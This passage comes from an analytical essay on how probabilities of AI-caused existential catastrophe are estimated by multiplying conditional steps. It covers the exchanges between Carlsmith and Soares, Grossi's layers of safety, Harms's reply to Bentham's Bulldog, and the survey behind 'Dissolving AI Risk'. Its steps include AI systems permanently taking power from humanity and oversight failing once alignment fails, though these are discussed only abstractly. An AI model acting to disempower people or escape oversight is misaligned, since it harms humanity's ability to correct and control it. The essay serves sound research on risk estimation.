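Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He argued that anyone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

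Carlsmith's numbers only partly fit this explanation. If he had been drawn to 50% whatever the question, his three-step estimate should have been about eight times his six-step estimate, but both were about 5%. The geometric mean of his probabilities was 61% in the six-step version and 36% in the three-step version, so he did adjust them to the number of steps. But Carlsmith did not think the match between the two estimates proved much.

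Soares also tested himself. He gave Carlsmith's three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that his quick numbers for the six-step version would give a lower result, and they did. He gave those steps 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that even he had not allowed enough for the effect. This is weak evidence, because he rounded to the nearest 5%, and raising the 90% to 95% would close about half the gap.

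His main argument is that a world that gets "one or two surprises deep" into the list probably contains some underlying force that connects all the stages and makes the later ones likely. The probabilities of the later steps should then become so high that splitting the argument into more steps hardly lowers the total. Likewise, for someone torn between the pessimist and the strong optimist, the probability that a layer of safety fails climbs from 50% to 90%.

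The size of this effect depends on how surprising the early steps are. The odds between two worldviews change ninefold after a step that has a 90% chance under one and a 10% chance under the other, but only by a factor of 1.1 if those chances are 95% and 85%. Carlsmith gave 80% to strong incentives for building planning systems, so those incentives would not have surprised him much. He gave 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. Soares's argument therefore has more force for the steps after that one, including the 40% chance Carlsmith gave to a trillion dollars of damage growing into a permanent loss of human control.

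Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways humanity might survive. Soares replied that this doesn't help, because any one of the listed ways is enough. A cautious person who gives each of six ways a 50% chance gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, leaving the same 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe as before. He proposed instead listing conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. For example, to survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

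Soares used those numbers, which he did not endorse, to show that a cautious person can get a low probability of either catastrophe or survival, depending on which one she breaks into required steps. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so she can check whether her estimates are consistent by doing both exercises. But his chain for survival may contain Yudkowsky's second error. If humanity could survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a hard technical problem and excellent researchers, then the three conditions are not all required and 22.5% is too low. Carlsmith answered that some arguments do consist of several separate claims, and that a good formulation shows how many.

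### Deferring to whoever predicted the early steps

Soares gave a further reason for high confidence in the later steps. The future usually surprises people, so if the first steps on a list written in advance come true, whatever produced the list was probably "onto something". Those early successes are evidence about the forecaster even if nobody can identify the underlying force.

AronT, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, developed the idea in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), with 75% confidence that the post's claims were largely correct. AronT thought that most discussions underrate the dependence between the steps and overrate the problem of missing routes, since a catastrophe that skips one of Carlsmith's premises is fairly unlikely. One source of dependence is general habits of thought. Someone who expects abrupt changes in many fields will tend to think that safe systems are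 hard to build and that a failure would quickly get out of hand. Someone who thinks society copes badly with strong incentives will expect companies to build dangerous systems and deploy them carelessly. AronT also looked for this dependence in the numbers that Carlsmith's reviewers gave.

But AronT thinks the larger problem would remain even for someone who had allowed for all such habits. People estimate AI risk largely because others disagree with them about it. If an early step that a sceptic thought unlikely happens, that is evidence against the sceptic's worldview and for the worldviews in which the step was likely. The sceptic may not understand those worldviews well enough to reason from them, and so may keep using the original worldview to answer questions about the later steps.

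AronT compares this to trading shares. Suppose a trader bets against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. On Thursday she should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if her reasons for the four trades are unrelated. Her losses have shown her that the market's prices were better than hers, and she can act on that without knowing how the market arrived at them.

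Bayes' rule supports this reasoning because it uses only the probabilities each side gave, not their reasons. Someone who leans strongly towards Paul might give Nora a weight of only 10%, which makes the odds 9 to 1 in Paul's favour. If three steps then happen that Nora put at 90% and Paul at 10%, the odds become 81 to 1 in Nora's favour, and the probability of the fourth step is 89%. That person should answer 89% even if Nora's account of the fourth step still sounds wrong to them.

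The calculation assumes that Nora is equally reliable on every subject. A market that prices Microsoft well probably prices Boeing well, because the same traders use the same methods for both. But someone who correctly predicted fast technical progress may know little about how governments respond to disasters. If so, her early successes are a weaker reason to defer to her on the later steps. A forecaster can also be right by luck. If a thousand people guess at random about three events that each have an even chance, about 125 will get all three right. A forecaster singled out only after her successes therefore deserves less credit than one whose predictions people were already following.

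### The logical-induction result

AronT supports the case for deference with a mathematical result about ideal reasoners. The result relies on *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which presents an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast computation can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

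Now take a simple program that produces an endless list of statements, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, which are consistent with what the reasoner can prove. Write Pₙ for the logical inductor's probabilities on day *n*. AronT's result is that

Pₙ(sₙ₊₁ given s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) → 1 as *n* → ∞

If the first *n* statements are assumed true, the probability of the next one approaches 1 as *n* grows. This holds even if the statements are logically unconnected and the reasoner doubted each of them separately. The proof combines two properties that Garrabrant and colleagues established. First, a logical inductor that takes on new assumptions is still a logical inductor. Second, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the theorems on any list that a fast program can generate, often long before it can prove them. Otherwise, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying shares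 in the next theorem on the list at too low a price.

This supports the general idea that a source can earn trust through its record alone, but it doesn't show how much trust a source has earned after five successes. The probabilities could stay at 1% for the first million statements and still approach 1 eventually. Under the rule of succession the step probabilities also approach 1, but the first six multiply to 1/7, or 14%, and the product keeps falling towards zero as the list grows. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only in the limit or "with poor convergence bounds", meaning that the algorithm may take extremely long to get close, and they call their account impractical. AronT's result also concerns lists generated by a fast program, which are very different from six premises that a philosopher chose by judgement.

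### Links between the layers of safety

The objection so far relies on what people learn when a step happens. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, looks instead for links between the steps themselves. He disputes the moderate optimist's total of 6.25% in *AI Survival Stories*, which comes from even odds on each of the four layers of safety. He argues that someone who is simply ignorant about the layers should get a higher number.

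Grossi's main example is the link between alignment and oversight. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, the best way to monitor it will probably be with other AI. That works only if the AI doing the monitoring is aligned, so once alignment has failed, oversight by AI has failed too. Grossi divides oversight into methods that rely on AI and methods that don't, and treats them as equally likely. With the AI methods gone, he halves the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%:

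0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This is one and a half times 6.25%, though Grossi calls it a rise of roughly a third. He then adds a third kind of oversight, an outright ban on powerful AI. A ban has already failed by this point, so only one of the three kinds remains. The chance that oversight works falls to about 17%, and the total rises to 10.4%.

Counting cases shows what the step from 50% to 25% requires. Take 1,000 futures in which AI has become extremely powerful and alignment works in 500. Suppose oversight also works in 500, by AI in 250 and by other means in 250. Oversight by AI works only where alignment works. If the other 250 successes are spread evenly, 125 of them fall among the 500 futures where alignment fails, which gives Grossi's 25%. But Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as incompatible with the other survival stories, so all 250 fall where alignment fails. The chance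 that oversight works there is then 250 out of 500, or 50%, and the total returns to 6.25%. Ignorance about the layers favours neither way of spreading the cases, so Grossi's increase comes from an extra assumption that he does not state.

The moderate optimist's 50% was also meant to be conditional. If she was picturing a world in which alignment had failed, she had already excluded methods that need aligned AI, and removing them again would count the same failure twice. Grossi's criticism applies to someone who wrote 50% without picturing that world, which is the first error Yudkowsky describes. But even if oversight were certain to fail after alignment did, the total would be 12.5%, well below the 32.8% for someone torn between the pessimist and the strong optimist. Grossi's links affect only the last layer, while doubt about which worldview is right affects every layer after the first.

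Grossi's general point about links is stronger than his numbers. Cappelen and colleagues called the challenges facing the four layers "structurally independent", but they acknowledged that strategic conflict between AI systems and people would make both alignment and oversight harder. Grossi adds a link through human action. Suppose a serious accident leads to an attempted ban, and AI research loses its funding. If powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, people will have to control it with outdated methods. He compares this to nuclear power, where he argues that the reaction to accidents slowed work on safer reactors and left the world relying on older ones. Such a link would hold whichever worldview is right, so averaging over worldviews can't account for it, and each worldview's own step probabilities have to include it.

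In *Responses to Critics* (December 2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered four other commentaries but did not discuss Grossi's. Their reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung is still relevant to it. Dung had described a future with many powerful AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this as a fifth survival story, and connected it to research on using weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. If such a future is possible, Grossi was wrong to assign no chance to oversight by AI after alignment fails, because some systems could be aligned even though others are not.

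Dung also objected that humanity might survive in ways nobody has listed, which would make the four-layer estimate too high. Grossi had shown how much the total can change when such ways are included. One extra layer for unknown survival stories, with a 50% chance of failing, halves the estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If that layer is split into four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the estimate drops to 0.4%. Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their figure is an upper bound in principle, but doubted that it is far too high. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons she might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. She could stay away for some other reason, but that would be unusual. Unlisted ways to survive would likewise each have much less than a 50% chance of working, particularly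 if all four listed ones had already failed.

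## The reply: proper conditional probabilities already contain the dependence

One reply is that multiplying is still valid when the steps depend on each other, because the chain rule holds for any events, including steps that share a cause. If that cause makes the fourth step almost certain once three have happened, the correct fourth factor is close to 100% and the product is correct. On the forum LessWrong, the joke name for denying this is the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

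Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that proper conditional probabilities already contain the dependence. They object to the numbers people put into the formula. But a commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" is ambiguous, because it could refer to breaking an event into stages at all or to particular mistakes people make when they do. A critic can then dismiss an estimate for having stages without showing that any of its numbers is wrong.

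### Measured steps and imagined steps

Suppose 1,000 people visit an online shop, and 100 of them came to buy something. Each of these buyers has an 80% chance of filling a basket and, if they do, an 80% chance of paying. The other 900 are only browsing, and for them both chances are 10%. So 80 buyers and 90 browsers fill a basket, and 64 buyers and 9 browsers pay.

The owner can't tell buyers from browsers. She counts 170 full baskets among 1,000 visitors (17%) and 73 payments among those 170 baskets (43%). Multiplying the two gives 7.3%, which is correct. Buyers are 10% of her visitors but 47% of the people with a full basket, and her 43% already reflects that, even if she has never thought about it. She would go wrong if she averaged buyers' and browsers' chances of paying for a full basket over all 1,000 visitors. That would give 17% for the second step and 2.9% overall.

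Businesses call this kind of chain a conversion funnel. Kaufman used the comparison to defend the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), in reply to Yudkowsky's criticism of his cryonics estimate. He wrote that funnel estimates are imperfect but do a lot better than guessing the overall rate directly. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had cited only two failures, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate, and that judging the method would take many more examples. Kaufman's estimate can't yet be counted as a failure, because nobody knows whether cryonics will work. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

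The comparison with funnels is imperfect because the shop owner can count how many people pay among those who have already filled a basket, and nobody can do that for cryonics or an AI catastrophe. A forecaster has to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened and then estimate the next one. Kaufman had tried to do this. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running him as a computer simulation would prove too expensive, because a world that had got that far would very probably have cheap and powerful computers. But he conceded Yudkowsky's point that imagined surprises are hard to take in fully, and thought people should take predictions made this way less seriously. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing, an error he corrected in a later version.

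### Carlsmith's answer to Soares

Carlsmith's point-by-point replies to Soares appear in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He rejected any general rule against breaking a claim into many parts, because some claims do have many separate parts. His example was the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating the chance of that should break it up and multiply the probabilities.

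For AI risk, Carlsmith thought the number was at least two, since AI has to arrive and people have to die as a result. He considered three close to the minimum. Three claims seemed to him clearly distinct: that AI will arrive by 2070, that making it safe is a real problem, and that humanity will fail to solve it. He thought reasonable people could have largely unrelated doubts about them.

He also had an answer for cases where a single factor drives several steps, which is to make the factor a premise. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should ask how likely that was, and then add the chance that he would win without being one. Applied to the invented Trump example, where the formidable campaigner had a 20% weight, this gives

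0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%

This is the average of products, so Carlsmith's remedy and the mixture are the same calculation. It gives 11%, whereas multiplying six factors of 50% gave 1.6%. The extra premise raises the estimate even though it lengthens the list, so the length of a list can't be what makes an estimate too low.

It is hard to find the right premise for AI. Carlsmith suggested that AI progress will be fast and concentrated in few hands, that civilisation is generally incompetent, or that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". He doubted that the main uncertainties are closely connected in the world itself. How hard it is to make AI safe seemed to him "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with when AI arrives and how well society responds. The best link he could find between them was therefore "epistemically-flavored", such as Yudkowsky being right.

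He has a point that the problem itself is equally hard whenever advanced AI arrives, but the chance that people solve it in time can depend on the date. When Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if advanced AI came only after 2070, Soares gave humanity much better odds. Carlsmith also said he had been thinking about revising his estimate for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of human control, because the two might occur together more often than he had allowed. So some of the links between steps are factual, and a forecaster has to include them whichever worldview is right.

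The link through Yudkowsky is different. If he is right, his general picture of the world is accurate, and in that picture these things are all likely, but his being right would not cause AI to arrive early or governments to fail. Someone who doesn't know whether he is right is unsure which worldview is accurate, like the gambler who doesn't know which coin she is tossing. So when Carlsmith calls the link epistemic, he is describing the worldview mixture, and the probabilities still have to include the dependence.

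Carlsmith even sketched an argument in this form. It had two parts: advanced AI arrives by 2070, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right that catastrophe is then more than X% likely. Soares's figures for the later steps, 95% and 95%, put X at about 90. Carlsmith put the arrival of such systems at 65%. With those numbers, somebody whose total is 5% can give Yudkowsky's side a weight of at most

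5% / (65% × 90%) = 8.5%

and even that assumes there is no danger at all if they are wrong. A reader who has multiplied her way to 5% can ask herself whether she is really that sure.

### Five safeguards that all have to fail

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

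| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| AI systems misbehave alarmingly, and people shut them down and ban them | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

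Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He agreed that a candidate who had passed Silver's first three stages would very probably pass the rest, but he didn't think the steps to an AI catastrophe depended on each other that strongly. Even if people had built misaligned agents and no warning had come, he thought it was far from guaranteed that everyone would die.

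Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that his opponent had avoided the most obvious errors. But he argued that people who tell themselves they are conditioning on the earlier stages have not necessarily done so.

Harms's evidence was the reasoning Bentham's Bulldog gave for his numbers. The second safeguard was ordinary training, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. Bentham's Bulldog expected the third safeguard to work partly because reinforcement learning could direct the AI's drives. Harms pointed out that by the third stage, that kind of training has already failed. The reasoning about the last safeguard contains a similar mistake. Bentham's Bulldog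 thought an AI might be unable to defeat humanity because it would need experiments that it couldn't hide. Harms replied that by this stage no warning has moved people to act, so it is unclear why the AI would need to hide anything.

Harms suggested merging the second and third safeguards into one with a 91% chance of working. This leaves the total unchanged, since 30% of 30% is 9%, but makes the combined confidence in the two safeguards easier to see. Correcting the double counting would raise the total. If removing the repeated reasons raised the third safeguard's chance of failing from 30% to 60%, the estimate would double to 5.2%. Bentham's Bulldog could make that correction without giving any weight to Harms's worldview, because the mistake lies in how he applied his own. He would still use the chain rule, with a corrected probability for the third safeguard.

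### The outside view at each step

Harms also criticized Bentham's Bulldog for writing that "if we take the outside view on each step", many steps in the argument for catastrophe are quite uncertain. Taking an outside view means judging a question by the general record or the spread of opinion rather than by the details of the case. Harms said that doing this at each step is exactly what the warning about multiple stages is meant to prevent.

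To show why, he divided the next hundred years into single years. Humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 if it survived 2026, and so on. When a forecaster gets to 2093 in the list, she knows nothing special about that year, so she puts the chance of survival at 99% as a reasonable outside view. If she does the same for every year, she gets a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

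The 99% may be fair for 2026. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that superintelligence is harmless and that it has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year. The chance of surviving the first year is then 99%. But humanity can reach 2093 only by surviving the 67 years before it, which is much more likely if superintelligence is harmless. Her probability of surviving 2093 should therefore be 99.6%, and her estimate of the risk for the whole century should be 43%. She wrote 99% for 2093 because she didn't update on those 67 years of survival.

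In his review, Bentham's Bulldog came close to the calculation that avoids this. He worried that people he respected gave much higher estimates, including the researcher Carl Shulman at 20%. He asked himself whether he was ten-to-one confident that Shulman's figure was unreasonable, and noted that even a small chance that a high estimate is right can raise the total. If he were exactly that confident, Shulman's 20% would get a weight of 1/11 and his own 2.6% the rest, for an average of 4.2%. But he then chose to take the outside view on each step, averaging the step probabilities instead of the totals, and expected to stay near his original figure.

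### Conditioning inside a worldview and reweighting between worldviews

Paul can condition each step correctly on the earlier ones and still give every step 10%. If a dangerous system gets through testing, he would blame one careless firm and expect regulators to stop the next. Nora conditions just as correctly, but she would conclude that the whole industry can't tell safe systems from dangerous ones. A reader who is unsure which of them is right also has to judge whose view is more likely to be true once a dangerous system has got through, and Paul and Nora can't settle that for her by refining their own numbers.

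For a step B that comes after a step A, her probability should be

P(B given A) = sum over worldviews of [ P(worldview given A) × P(B given A, in that worldview) ]

The first factor in each term, P(worldview given A), is the worldview's weight after updating on A, and the second is a conditional probability within that worldview. Someone who averages with fixed weights uses P(worldview) as the first factor instead, so her result can be wrong even if every second factor is right.

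The three-step version of Carlsmith's argument is a good test because both he and Soares gave numbers for it. Suppose a reader accepts that each conditioned correctly within his own worldview, and gives Soares a 20% chance of being right and Carlsmith 80%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Weight on Soares beforehand | Average with updated weights | Average with weights fixed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
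| Advanced planning systems become possible | 65% | 85% | 20% | 69% | 69% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 25% | 50% | 47% |
| Unsafe ones take power from humanity for good | 20% | 95% | 47% | 55% | 35% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | | 19% | 11% |

Averaging the two men's totals also gives 19%. Averaging each step with fixed weights gives 11%, and most of the gap comes from the last step. The reader's 35% for that step is an average of two properly conditional probabilities, so she can truthfully say that every number she used assumes the earlier steps. But she averaged them using her original weights. If the first two steps have happened, Soares has been right about a claim that he put at 95% and Carlsmith put at 35%, so her trust in Soares should have risen from 20% to 47%.

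A consistency check won't reveal her mistake, because probabilities of 69%, 47% and 35% break no rule and could be someone else's honest views. But a person who starts with a 20% weight on Soares and accepts both his numbers and Carlsmith's can't hold them. The shop owner avoids this problem without trying because most of the browsers leave before she counts the payments, while a reader with two worldviews has to do the equivalent sorting in her head.

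If she does this, the defenders of multiplication are right about her. Her factors are 69%, 50% and 55%, their product is 19%, and she doesn't need to average totals as well. Carlsmith may have done the same when he chose his own numbers. Multiplying and being uncertain aren't enough to make his estimate too low.

Readers also can't tell from the published numbers whether he reweighted. The probabilities for the four layers of safety rose from 50% to 90% because each worldview gave every layer the same chance of failing. Real steps differ in how likely they are to begin with, so their reweighted probabilities may not rise steadily. The updated column in the table falls and then rises, and a step with a final probability of 40% might have been at 20% before reweighting. A critic who wants to show that an estimate is too low has to look at how the forecaster reached it, as Harms did with Bentham's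 Bulldog's reasons.

### Arguments that survival needs many things to go right

Pessimists also multiply probabilities, as Harms did when he argued against the fourth safeguard, which relies on alarming misbehaviour. For it to save humanity, he wrote, an AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. By his opponent's own arithmetic, if each of these five requirements has an 80% chance, the chance of meeting them all is about one in three, so a 60% chance that the safeguard works seemed to him wildly overconfident.

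A commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that if catastrophe needs many things to happen, survival needs only one of them to fail. This is true of the five safeguards taken together. But Harms was discussing only one safeguard, and a single safeguard can have several parts that must all work.

Harms's calculation is more vulnerable to the charge he made against others. A society that notices the danger early and unites against it is probably also better than most at enforcing a ban. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, or incompetent, with a 65% chance. The average for each requirement is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all five is 44%, which is a third higher than his figure but still well below 60%.

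The effect is larger with a longer list. A pessimist might argue that 24 things will change once AI systems are too powerful for anyone to correct, and that safety methods have to cope with every change. Multiplying 95% for each change gives a 29% chance of coping with all 24. To reach 90%, an optimist would have to give each change about 99.6%. Methods that carry over well to new conditions will probably cope with most of the changes for the same reason, so that figure is less reckless than it sounds. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the methods handle each change 99.6% of the time or 90.4% of the time also gives each change 95%, but her chance for all 24 is 50%.

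Image generators are a case where such a list would have misled people. A sceptic could once have listed everything a program must learn to make pictures that people enjoy, from the shape of hands and birds to which colours go well together, and multiplied the probabilities to get almost zero. These abilities turned out to be closely related, and the programs now exist. The comparison only partly supports the optimist, because developers made many bad image generators before they made good ones, and a bad picture does little harm. The pessimist's argument concerns a transition that people may have to get right the first time.

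Past success can also be evidence against future success. If a company fixed three faults in its AI but noticed each one only after it caused trouble, it is less likely to catch a fourth before it does damage. A company that foresaw all three would deserve more trust. Both companies have solved every problem so far, so a forecaster needs to know how they did it before she can tell whether to raise or lower her next probability estimate.

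Soares's chain of three conditions gave humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that nobody should be certain that humanity needs all three, and if it doesn't, 22.5% is too low. If humanity were certain to survive with all three conditions met and had a 20% chance otherwise, its total chance would be 38%.

Soares still thought that survival depends mostly on several conditions all holding. He thought a forecaster who treats any one of several conditions as enough for survival, as Carlsmith did, will overestimate its probability unless she is very good at pushing conditional probabilities towards 0% or 100%. He saw no sign of this skill in Carlsmith's numbers.

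## The case for treating each step as a separate question

Someone could accept all the arithmetic about mixtures and still multiply six factors of 50%, as long as she denied that either Nora or Paul must be right about everything. Nora might be right that testing will miss dangerous systems, while Paul might be right that governments will contain the damage. If either of them can be right at each of the six steps, there are 64 possible combinations, and only two of them match Nora's or Paul's complete worldview. In 50 of the 64, Nora is right about two, three or four steps.

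Suppose the reader considers all 64 combinations equally likely. Multiplying the step probabilities within each combination and then averaging the 64 results gives 1.6%, the same as multiplying the average probabilities for each step. If the first step happened, the reader would trust Nora more on that step but would have no reason to trust her more on the second, so the reader's probability for the second step would stay at 50%.

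People who take this third position can agree that the average of products is correct. What they dispute is the weights, because they think disagreement about one step is largely separate from disagreement about the next. But the steps have to be very nearly separate for the low total to survive. If the reader gives a 20% chance to one of the two being right about everything, and 80% to the 64 equally likely combinations, her total is

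0.2 × 26.6% + 0.8 × 1.6% = 6.6%

which is four times as high.

### Different knowledge for different steps

The main reason to treat the steps separately is that they require different knowledge. How soon anyone can build very capable AI depends on chips and algorithms. Whether firms deploy it too early depends on markets and law, and whether people could take back control depends partly on politics. Carlsmith had something like this in mind when he told Soares that reasonable people could have largely unrelated doubts about his three claims.

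Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call the corresponding procedure for group decisions premise-based. The group first combines its members' answers to the basic questions, then derives everything else from the results. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker and its number of workers, which multiply to give its GDP. The averages are €103,000 and 30 million, so the derived GDP is €3,090 billion. Averaging the experts' own GDP figures gives €3,016 billion. The product of averages is higher here because the expert with the highest estimate of the number of workers also had the lowest estimate of output per worker.

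Dietrich and List find the premise-based approach plausible when some quantities are clearly basic and others follow from them. Their earlier paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, extends the idea to probabilities. But the result depends on which questions the group treats as basic. There may be no clear way to choose them in a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

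An argument about AI risk has the same drawback. Averaging Nora's and Paul's answers at each of six steps and multiplying the averages gives 1.6%. If the steps are merged into three pairs, Nora gives each pair 81% and Paul gives each 1%, so the average is 41% and the total is 6.9%. Two groups of three steps give 13.3%, and a single question gives 26.6%. If all 64 combinations of Nora's and Paul's answers were equally likely, every grouping would give 1.6%. A total that changes when the steps are regrouped is therefore a sign that the answers are not independent.

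### What averaging removes

Another reason to average at each step is that individual answers contain errors, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but the middle one was 1,207 pounds, close to the true weight of 1,198.

For a chain of steps, it can matter a lot whether people's errors cancel before or after they draw their conclusions. Suppose two steps will both happen, and 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about either one, independently. If they vote on each step separately, there is about a 96% chance that the majority will be right both times. But only about 36% of the people will say yes to both steps, so a single vote on whether both will happen would almost certainly give the wrong answer.

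The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) that voting on the parts is always better than voting on the conclusion if the aim is to be right for the right reasons. If only the final answer matters, voting on the parts is still usually more reliable, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes better, as they also found in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised the 2006 model and again favoured a procedure based on reasons.

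These results concern yes-or-no votes, and probabilities behave differently. If people's errors at different steps are unrelated and cancel out on average, then multiplying each person's probabilities together and averaging the products also gives the right answer, but with more scatter. Averaging each step first has a large advantage when each person errs in the same direction at every step. Suppose the true probability of each of six steps is 50%, but half of a group says 80% for every step and the other half says 20%. Averaging at each step gives 50%, and multiplying those averages gives the correct 1.6%. Averaging each person's product gives 13.1%, about eight times too high.

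Those people's answers look very much like Nora's and Paul's. If the two halves differ because of a habit with numbers, averaging early removes an error. If one half understands AI and the other doesn't, averaging early removes the dependence between the steps and makes the estimate too low.

Averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. Dietrich and List point out that people talk to each other, rely on the same evidence and come under the same influences, any of which can mislead them all at once. Larger groups may still be more reliable than smaller ones, but adding people usually doesn't make a group certain to be right.

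### Recombining estimates of alien life

The best-known attempt to apply the step-by-step approach to AI risk used a method from astronomy. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations exist in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life begins, and how long civilisations last. Published answers range from 0.0003 to 100 million. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) used this disagreement to measure researchers' uncertainty. They picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the seven values, and repeated this many times. A single product might combine one author's view of star formation with another's view of the origin of life.

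In about 30% of these synthetic estimates, the expected number of civilisations is below one. An apparently empty galaxy should therefore not be very surprising, even though 64% of the original estimates were above 100.

Recombining estimates of the factors makes sense if the factors are independent. Sandberg and colleagues wrote that the Drake factors were meant to represent independent groups of causes. They also checked two physical links, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts that affect many planets at once, and found that the effect was modest. But even if the factors are independent in nature, one author's estimates of them may be correlated. Sandberg and colleagues note that results seem to depend heavily on whether an author is an optimist or a pessimist, and random recombination mixes optimists' estimates with pessimists'.

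### The survey behind "Dissolving AI Risk"

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) applied the method to Carlsmith's argument. Its author, a health economist, entered it in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to test its own estimates. The Future Fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

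The author looked for models that gave a probability to each step and found only Carlsmith's, for which ten reviewers had given alternative numbers. To fit the contest's question, the author dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that somebody invents AGI, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause by deliberately misusing AGI. Forty-two readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk then answered a survey. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

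| Step, given the ones before it | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
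| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Total, when asked directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

All of these figures except the product are geometric means of the odds, which are more sensitive than plain averages to answers near 0% or 100%. The experts differed from the whole group mainly on the fifth step, whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

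The author then built 5,000 synthetic forecasters. Each one took its answer to the first step from a randomly chosen respondent, its answer to the second from a new random choice, and so on. If all 42 people answered every question, there are about 5.5 billion possible synthetic forecasters, of which 42 match a real person's full set of answers.

The synthetic totals had a geometric mean of 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure, and an arithmetic mean of about 9.6%. About half of the totals were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The author concluded that the risk is probably low, but that if it isn't, it may be much higher than people expected.

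The totals cluster at the low end because a single low answer makes the whole product low. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% at the last step can't raise that total. This makes the headline figure sensitive to extreme answers, some of which may be mistakes. The author admitted that respondents had understood "alignment" in different ways. When a commenter suggested leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. So the method doesn't reliably remove individual error, since one respondent's three strange answers can each lower the totals of a different set of synthetic forecasters.

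### The author's defence of independence

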